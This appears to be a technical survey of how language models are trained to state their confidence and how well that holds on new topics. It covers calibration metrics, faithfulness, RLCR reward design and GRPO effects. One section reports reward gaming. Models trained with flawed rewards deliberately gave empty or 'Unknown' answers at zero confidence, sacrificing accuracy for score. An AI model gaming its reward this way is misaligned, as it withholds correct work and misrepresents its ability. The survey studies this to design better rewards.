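# How well language models' trained expressions of uncertainty hold up under pressure and on unfamiliar topics

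## What it means for a statement of uncertainty to be accurate, faithful and robust

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to produce right and wrong answers that read alike, so a reader often cannot tell from the prose how far to rely on an answer. One remedy is for the model to express how sure it is. Developers can ask for this in the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model (train it further) to do it. This report calls a model fine-tuned in this way a confidence-trained model, and a model that is only prompted for its confidence an ordinary chat model. The distinction matters because a failure in an ordinary chat model does not show that the training fails.

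A model can express uncertainty as a stated confidence, which is a number or a fixed category, or as a hedge, which is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty. For example, a model asked who produced the film *No Clue* might state its confidence by replying "Carl Bessai, 80% confident". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, recorded a hedged answer to the same question: "I'm not certain, but I believe Carl Bessai was the producer".

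Researchers can easily score numerical statements of uncertainty, but they first have to convert hedges into probabilities, using studies of how people read such words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) matched "possible" to probabilities of 40–55%, "likely" to 55–70%, "very likely" to 80–90% and "certain" to anything above 90%.

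An expression of either form can be wrong about the world, as when only half of a model's "80%" answers are correct. It can also misrepresent the model's own certainty, as when the model answers firmly but gives a different answer when asked the same question again. Detecting the second kind of error requires a measure of the model's certainty that doesn't rely on what the model says about it.

### Measures of internal confidence

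Researchers take such readings, known collectively as internal confidence, mainly from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a quantity called P(True).

At each step of generation, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B", relative to the other letters, can serve as the model's confidence in B. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure, because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, which mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", where only the wording is uncertain. Each extra token also tends to shrink the product, so a longer answer can look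 less certain just because of its length.

Sampling avoids part of this problem. One puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the generation, and checks how often the answers agree. The version that Kuhn and colleagues proposed, semantic entropy, works as follows:

1. Sample a set of answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, and a smaller language model makes that judgement.
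3. Add up the probabilities within each group c to get p(c), then compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. An entropy of zero means that every sample had the same meaning, so low entropy corresponds to high confidence.

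Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer it had generated earlier, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read off the probability of the token for "True". This is still a token probability, but it concerns whether the answer is correct, not how it is worded. The models were mostly pretrained ones without further training, with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

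In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of the field, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) stress that uncertainty has no ground truth, unlike an answer, which can be checked against an encyclopedia. None of these quantities is therefore the model's true uncertainty, and they can disagree badly. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that chose option D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which looks like complete certainty. Five samples then produced D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct option was B. A token with a probability near 1 would almost always be chosen again under identical conditions, so the samples presumably came from a different sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or a different prompt. The measured uncertainty therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the model.

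Measured confidence also depends on how a method compares sampled answers. If half the samples place Barack Obama's birth in "Honolulu, Hawaii" and half in "Hawaii", a method that requires each answer to imply the other finds disagreement, while a method that only looks for contradictions finds none. Training a chat model on human feedback also changes its token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of such a model looked badly miscalibrated, and that the same temperature adjustment largely corrected them on three tests. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper on models that write out long reasoning, calls internal confidence an "estimator-dependent proxy", a description that broadly fits all of these measures.

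Internal confidence is also different from correctness. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a case in which all five of a model's samples repeat one wrong answer, so semantic entropy is zero. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where a model that commits early to a wrong path reaches the same wrong result across samples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that gives the same false answer every time may be sure of it, in which case semantic entropy is a fair measure of the model's certainty even though it detects errors poorly.

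### Accuracy: calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

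ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Some researchers calculate it using bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

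Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Lower is again better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can bring it to zero even if its stated probabilities carry no information about which answers are correct.

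Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (sometimes called AUC) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

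These measures can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might answer twenty questions on a familiar topic, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. Seven of the first ten answers are correct, and five of the second ten.

- **ECE.** The 90% group is off by 0.20 and the 60% group by 0.10. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.
- **Brier score.** At 90%, a correct answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 5.1, and dividing by twenty gives 0.255.
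- **AUROC.** Twelve correct and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 35 of them, and 46 are ties. That gives (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60.

On a new topic, the model states the same confidences, but only four of the 90% answers and three of the 60% answers are correct. The table compares its results on both topics with those of a second model, which gets the same twelve familiar questions right but states 60%, its average accuracy, every time.

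| | Familiar topic | New topic | Familiar topic, always "60%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.395 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

On the new topic, the stated numbers are too high by 40 points on average, but the 90% answers are still right more often than the 60% answers. AUROC falls by about 0.05, which is roughly half of its already small margin over chance. Someone who knew the accuracies on the new topic could read "90%" as 40% and "60%" as 30%, which would bring the ECE to zero without changing how the answers rank. Calibration can therefore fail while much of the ranking remains intact. The ranking can also fail. If three answers in each group had been correct, AUROC would have fallen to 0.50.

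The same separation appears in real models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probabilities that the forecasting model EF-8B gives for its answers with a confidence estimate read from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. The two signals had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the internal estimate. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

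The last column of the table shows why calibration alone is not enough. Always stating the average beats the original model on both ECE and Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Xia and colleagues found the same in a simulation of 100,000 questions, where an estimator that always stated the overall average had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A high AUROC can also mislead. Another of their simulated estimators reached 0.83 by stating the difficulty of each question and ignoring the answer.

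How much discrimination a model needs depends on the use. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also discard 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. They put most published results on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, so filtering answers with even the better signals in use today would discard many correct ones.

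### Faithfulness

Calibration compares a statement with the facts. Faithfulness compares it with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. In the definition that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024, each claim in a response has a decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim judging by the wording alone. In practice a language model plays the reader. In the examples that guided this judge, an answer opening with "I think" had a decisiveness of 0.8, and an answer that left two options open had 0.5. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the claim. Then:

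faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If an answer sounds 90% sure and eight of the 20 samples are consistent with it, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.9 − 0.4| = 0.5. Hedging too much lowers the score just as hedging too little does.

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bins by internal confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average across the bins. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A score of 1 is perfect, and by convention 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. A model scores 0.5 if it always sounds certain while its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the average gap between the two is then one half. Ordinary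 chat models with a plain prompt behaved much like this in the 2024 tests, scoring between 0.52 and 0.57.

The formula gives a cMFG of 0.75 to a model that hedges every answer at exactly 50%, even though its wording never changes. The hedge is never more than 0.5 away from the model's internal confidence, and the average gap is 0.25. A score in the 0.70s therefore doesn't prove that hedges follow the model's uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether linguistic and internal confidence rise and fall together from whether they are close in value. cMFG measures closeness, so testing whether they rise and fall together requires a correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence.

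A model can be calibrated without being faithful. For example, a model that is right on 60% of geography questions and says "60%" each time has an ECE of zero. But that figure reflects its average accuracy on geography questions, not its uncertainty about each one. If all 20 sampled answers agree on some questions and only four agree on others, the stated confidence is 40 percentage points too low on the first group and 40 points too high on the second.

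A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated. If it gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples and sounds certain, its faithfulness is 1 and its calibration on that question could not be worse. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes". The 2024 paper makes the same point with a thought experiment about a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy material and is very confident of it. A hedge such as "I'm really not sure" would be calibrated, because the claim is false, but it would misrepresent the model's confidence.

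Yona's two papers argue for faithfulness as the goal because it is attainable. A model may be unable to identify which of its answers are false, but in principle it always has access to its own uncertainty. The argument is sound, but faithfulness does little for someone who acts on a confident wrong answer, and Yona, Geva and Matias accept that only better knowledge can remove those errors. A user who cannot check the answer needs calibration. Faithfulness matters for whether the model's words report its uncertainty at all. The 2026 paper warns that a model might learn the style of faithful hedging from a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. That rule could score well on ordinary test questions, because models often are less certain about rare names. It would fail when the name is rare but the model is certain of the right answer.

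### Robustness

We can test whether an expression of uncertainty rests on such a rule by changing the circumstances and checking whether the expression changes. A robust expression should stay the same when nothing relevant changes, for instance when a prompt says "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question". It should also change when accuracy or evidence changes, for instance when the questions get harder or a user points out an arithmetic slip.

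Either demand is easy to meet alone. A model whose stated confidence is always 80% is perfectly steady. The model in the twenty-answer example is just as steady across topics, but its confidence should change from one topic to the next.

Xia and colleagues devised scores for both demands. Robustness is high if confidence barely varies across equivalent prompts, and stability is high if it barely varies across answers that mean the same thing. They also scored sensitivity, which measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. They tested 11 released models by prompting them for a confidence, without training them to give one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the models' stated confidence scored an average of 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity. The models gave nearly the same number whatever answer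 they had produced, so testing only with reworded prompts would have produced an excellent result.

It is not always obvious which changes to a prompt should affect a model's confidence. An instruction to play a character should lower it if the instruction makes the model less accurate, even though the instruction seems irrelevant to the question. A new phrasing may lead the model to a different answer, which may warrant a different confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore compared confidence only across prompts that had led to equivalent answers. More generally, a change in stated confidence is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also measures accuracy or internal confidence before and after the prompt changes.

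The two standards can still conflict. Suppose a user raises a persuasive but false objection to a correct answer, and the model's samples, which had all agreed, begin to disagree. The objection gives no good reason to doubt the answer, so the model's stated confidence should stay the same if it is meant to follow the evidence, but it has to drop if it is meant to be faithful to the model.

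## What the training objectives guarantee, and where the guarantee stops

Developers use two main methods to train models to state their confidence. In supervised fine-tuning, they attach a confidence label to each of the model's answers and train the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own number, and a formula calculates a reward from that number and whether the answer was correct. Either method can make stated confidence match accuracy on the training questions. But a model can learn to give the right numbers on those questions in more than one way, and these ways lead to different results when the questions change.

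### Supervised training on confidence labels

Nobody can look up the correct confidence for an answer, so developers have to construct the training labels. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) based these on the model's accuracy on each type of question. They divided arithmetic into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, and tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each one. If GPT-3 got 19% of a sub-task right, every answer in that sub-task was labelled "19%", including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 labelled answers.

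A model can fit these labels perfectly without checking a single answer, by recognising the sub-task and producing the number that goes with it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Training would then push a model that was justifiably 95% confident towards the lower label. Training on such labels penalises a model for judging the individual answer whenever the question is easier or harder than others of its type. The labels also don't specify how confident the model should be on a type of question it has never seen.

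Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 took this shortcut by fitting a simple regression to three visible cues (the number of digits, the operator and the number format). The regression did worse than the fine-tuned model on new tasks, so those three cues don't fully explain the model's performance. However, a large model can extract much richer cues from a question.

Developers can also make the labels finer, for example by sampling many answers to the same question and using the share that are correct. Without an answer key, they can use the share of samples that agree with the answer, which is how Eikema and colleagues chose their hedges. Labels based on agreement train faithfulness instead of calibration.

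A success rate for each question removes the shortcut by type, but all answers to the question still share one label, so the model only has to judge how hard the question is. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, addressed this by sampling 50 answers per question and mixing the success rate with the correctness of the individual answer:

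label = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are correct) + ½ × (1 if this answer is correct, 0 if not)

If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, the correct answers get a label of 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3. The average label is still 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but a model now fits the labels better if it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### The RLCR reward

Reinforcement learning can score each answer separately, without anyone estimating a success rate first. The best-known version is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

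reward = z − (c − z)²

This is one point for being right, minus the Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

In the last form, the term (c − p)² is zero only when c = p, so stating the true probability is always best. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.45 if it states 90%. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would average only 0.04, even if the model correctly stated 20%.

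The point for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. On a hard question, being wrong on purpose is much easier than being right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score.

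Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula by starting instead with a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least t confident. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If p is the model's probability of being correct, the expected reward for answering is zero exactly when p = t, so the model should answer above that point and abstain below it. They first tried putting a random t in each training prompt, but this failed. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

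They then had the model state a confidence c and counted its answer as an abstention whenever c was below t. Rescaling the rewards and averaging them over all t from 0 to 1 gives 2cz − c², which is the RLCR reward. One can therefore read RLCR as training a model to serve users with every level of risk tolerance, giving equal weight to each level.

The guarantee concerns only correctness. The reward doesn't depend on internal confidence, so a model that gets the right numbers from features of the question gets the same reward as one that reports its own uncertainty. The reward also scores each number separately, so a model could give 80% to one answer and, in another sample, 70% to a competing answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to responses that list several answers with a confidence for each. When only one answer can be right, they needed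 an additional reward to keep the total confidence at or below 1.

### Rewards that favour deliberate errors

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, and it is the usual one in machine learning. Replacing the Brier score with it gives a reward of 1 + ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, and its expected reward is

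p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With the log score, an honest attempt with a probability p = 0.5 of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives ln 1 = 0, so the model gets a higher reward by doing this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only when p is above about 0.648. The Brier score has the same problem if its weight is too large. Doubling the weight makes the expected reward 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5.

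Tan and colleagues give a simple test for such flaws in a proper scoring rule. At a confidence close to zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The RLCR reward passes because both earn 0. The doubled Brier score fails because a correct answer earns −1, and the logarithmic score fails because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

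They then trained small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random. HotpotQA is a reading task that requires combining several passages.

| Reward | Honest attempt pays above | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p = 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | p = 0 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
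| Correctness and doubled Brier | p = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | p = 0.648 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses in accuracy follow the order the theory predicts, and they are proportionally largest on hard questions, where giving up improves the model's score most. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model trained on correctness alone got 63% of the easy questions right, but the one trained with the logarithmic score gave up on most of those too, so not all of these answers can be taken as honest admissions of ignorance.

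A flawed reward doesn't always cause this damage. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on the easier BigMath set the doubled Brier score lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Damani and colleagues likewise found that their logarithmic version collapsed completely on a toy task of predicting random draws, where the model was usually unsure, but reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Models presumably learn the trick more readily when most of their answers fall below the break-even point, although Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions open.

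The logarithmic score can be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19, which limits the problem to probabilities below 1/203. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

### A guarantee about the training questions

The derivation above concerns one answer with a known p. But an answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, so p can only describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information. In practice, p is the share of correct answers among cases that the model does not distinguish. The guarantee from training therefore depends on which distinctions the model learns to make.

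Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that real models only approximately minimise their loss, and do so within a limited family of predictors that probably doesn't include the true probabilities. They show that calibration still follows if no simple adjustment of the predictions would reduce the loss by much. For example, if only 60% of a model's "80%" answers are correct in training, changing every "80%" to "60%" would improve its score, so a well-optimised model should not have that error left. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) contains a similar theorem for language models, which says that a model is calibrated on a set of inputs if and only if no such adjustment would improve its score on that set, and which implies nothing about other inputs.

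Calibration in this sense is also compatible with very crude rules. Suppose that half of the training questions are of an easy type, where each answer has a 90% chance of being right. The rest are of a hard type, where half of the answers have a 60% chance and the other half have none. A model could follow any of three rules, all perfectly calibrated:

| Rule for stating confidence | Average RLCR reward |
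|---|---|
| Always state 60% | 0.36 |
| State 90% on the easy type and 30% on the hard type | 0.45 |
| As above, but on the hard type state 60% or 0% depending on the answer | 0.495 |

A model that recognises only the type of question gets two-thirds of the possible improvement over stating the same confidence every time. It can gain the remaining third only by examining individual answers. RLCR rewards this, while labels based on question type do not. But if easily recognised types explain most of the variation in accuracy, a model can score well with little attention to its own answers.

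A rule for stating confidence that works in training can fail on new questions. Suppose a model has learned to state 80% confidence on questions that look a certain way, and that it answered 80% of such questions correctly in training. It then meets a topic where the questions look the same but its answers have only a 50% chance of being right. Stating 80% would earn an expected reward of 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, while stating 50% would earn 0.25. Training never applied the reward formula to these questions, so it never penalised the model for overstating its confidence on them.

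A model that had learned to assess each answer might have lowered its confidence on the new topic. But both models could have earned the same reward during training, so the objective gives no reason to expect one over the other. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may favour the more general solution, because the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing and has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves. The theorem doesn't cover these hypotheses about how training proceeds. In the paper's main experiment, ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on six unfamiliar datasets.

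Calibration can worsen when problems get harder, even within one subject. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the same reward and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.032 on AIME 2024, where its accuracy was 76%. The error rose to 0.077 on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 62%, and to 0.177 on BeyondAIME, where accuracy was 40%. The test sets are small, with only 100 problems in BeyondAIME, but the pattern is what one would expect if stated confidence falls more slowly than accuracy.

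### When optimisation misses the target

Even on the training questions, a model may not reach the optimum that the formula defines. Rewards with the same optimum can then produce different models, because they penalize deviations from it differently. Under RLCR, overstating confidence lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. When an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, stating 90% confidence lowers the expected reward under this formula about four times as much as stating 10%.

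They arranged eight rewards from the most tolerant of overconfidence to the least. The trained models generally became less overconfident in that order, except for one whose results on DeepMath-103K suffered from badly formatted answers. A sound incentive does not ensure that training will go well. The reward in the example above gives no incentive to answer wrongly, yet with Qwen 2.5 (3B) it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone.

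Another problem comes from the standard algorithm for this kind of training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division undoes the effect of a proper scoring rule when models predict chance events. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling or altering a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, and removing the division reduced it to 0.04 with almost no change in accuracy.

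*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the spread of rewards makes training aim at a distorted target. This target is each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so the results sum to 1. If an event has a 70% chance and rewards are twice as spread out when it doesn't happen, the target becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. Bereket and Leskovec found that the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident, which makes the model more confident still. In their simulation, predictions ended up at 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available.

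The proof assumes that all responses in a group have the same outcome, as forecasts of one event do. Some answers to a factual question can be right and others wrong, so the result doesn't transfer directly to RLCR. Damani et al. and Tan et al. removed the division anyway.

The limited range of confidences a model starts with does affect question answering directly. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three released models without this kind of confidence training. The stated confidences clustered on the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based only on what it produces, so it provides little information about confidences the model rarely states.

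Wang and colleagues give a formula for this when a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. The pressure to state a value more often is the model's current probability of stating it, multiplied by the difference between that value's score and the model's current average score. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model states 90% in 99 of 100 cases and 50% in the other, the pressure towards 50% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time. In a group of 32 responses, the number Damani and colleagues sampled, "50%" would be absent about 72% of the time.

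When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise during training. They conclude that the model only shifted its confidence among a few common values to match its average accuracy. That conclusion looks too strong, since in their own evaluation on eight mathematics benchmarks, average AUROC was 0.72 before any training and 0.82 after RLCR. But the narrow range of confidence values clearly remained a handicap, because between an easier and a harder benchmark, accuracy fell by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%.

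Results from Damani and colleagues fit this account. When they applied RLCR to Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without chat training, it reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and used the full range of confidences. When they applied it to Qwen3-8B, one of the models in which Wang and colleagues found the narrow range, the ECE only reached 0.23.

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on their mixed labels before reinforcement learning. In the raw data, 61% of these labels were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. They drew equal numbers of examples for each label value so that the model would start with a wide spread of confidences. With this fine-tuning, RLCR's average ECE on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.14 to 0.09, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Both measures also improved for the four other reinforcement learning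 methods they tried.

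## Training experiments tested on new topics and tasks

Training objectives guarantee nothing about questions unlike those in training, so only experiments can show whether stated confidence transfers. The smallest change researchers have tested is new questions from the same dataset. A new topic is a bigger change, and a new answer format, such as short answers after training on multiple choice, usually comes with a new topic. The largest change is a new kind of judgement, such as picking which of two questions the model is more likely to get right instead of rating one answer. The models in this section are confidence-trained unless otherwise noted.

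A useful baseline for these results is a model that has learned only its average accuracy on the training questions and gives that number as its confidence every time. If it got 30% right in training and gets 70% right on a new topic, its ECE there is 0.40. Its AUROC is 0.50 on every topic. A model whose confidence transfers should have a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

### GPT-3 on unfamiliar arithmetic

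In an early experiment of this kind from 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, using its success rate on each type of question as the label. They then tested it on two sets of unfamiliar arithmetic. One set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other had multiplication and division questions. GPT-3's original answers stayed fixed, so the training could only affect its stated confidence in them.

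GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% in training and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a calibrated model had to become much more confident on those questions. On multiplication and division, it was somewhat less accurate than in training. The table compares the stated numbers with a constant guess (the single number that scored best on the training set) and with two kinds of token probability. Squared error is the Brier score times 100. Calibration error, in percentage points, is similar to ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

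| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: squared error | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: squared error | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
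| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

On the questions with several right answers, the stated numbers did much better than the constant, although GPT-3 was still underconfident and their calibration error was still about half the constant's. On multiplication and division, their squared error was no better than the constant's, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. That set favors the constant because accuracy there was close to accuracy in training. But the untrained token probabilities had a squared error of only 10.4, so GPT-3 had useful information about these answers that its stated numbers didn't reflect.

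The result also depends on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, its squared error on the questions with several right answers was 36.3, compared with 40.1 for a constant guess, but its calibration error was slightly worse than that of the constant guess. GPT-3 gets most multiplication and division wrong, so confidence labels above 50% were rare in training, but they were appropriate for most of the test questions. The fine-tuned model also seemed to state only the exact numbers that had appeared in its training labels.

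Neither numbers nor words were consistently better for expressing confidence. In a second version, GPT-3 learned five categories of confidence instead of percentages. Its squared error was higher than with percentages on the questions with several right answers (29.0) and lower on multiplication and division (12.7). The category names were arbitrary first names such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than names running from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 evidently did not need the everyday meaning of the words to learn to express confidence with them.

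Lin and colleagues used the version with categories for the comparison with their regression on surface cues. On multiplication and division, the regression had a squared error of 17.7, clearly worse than GPT-3's 12.7. On the questions with several right answers, the squared errors were almost equal (29.7 for the regression and 29.0 for GPT-3), but GPT-3 had a lower calibration error (24.0 against 31.2).

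Even the clearer of these leads may arise because GPT-3 could use more information from the question. A regression trained on addition and subtraction presumably learns nothing about operators missing from its training data, whereas GPT-3 had already learned something about prime numbers. It could have rated a request for any number below 100 as easy without assessing its own answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the content and format of the questions changed little, since every question was still short arithmetic. They favour the view that GPT-3 used features it had acquired before fine-tuning, a claim that later studies of model internals examine.

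### New questions of a familiar kind

Later experiments used broader training data. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their training questions came from the datasets MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice, mostly with ten options), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia with short answers).

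For each question, they sampled ten answers and calculated the share that matched the most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct in the dataset, and used this accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the label. On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement among eight of the ten samples might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.

The training worked well on new questions from the same dataset. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC did not come from more accurate answers.

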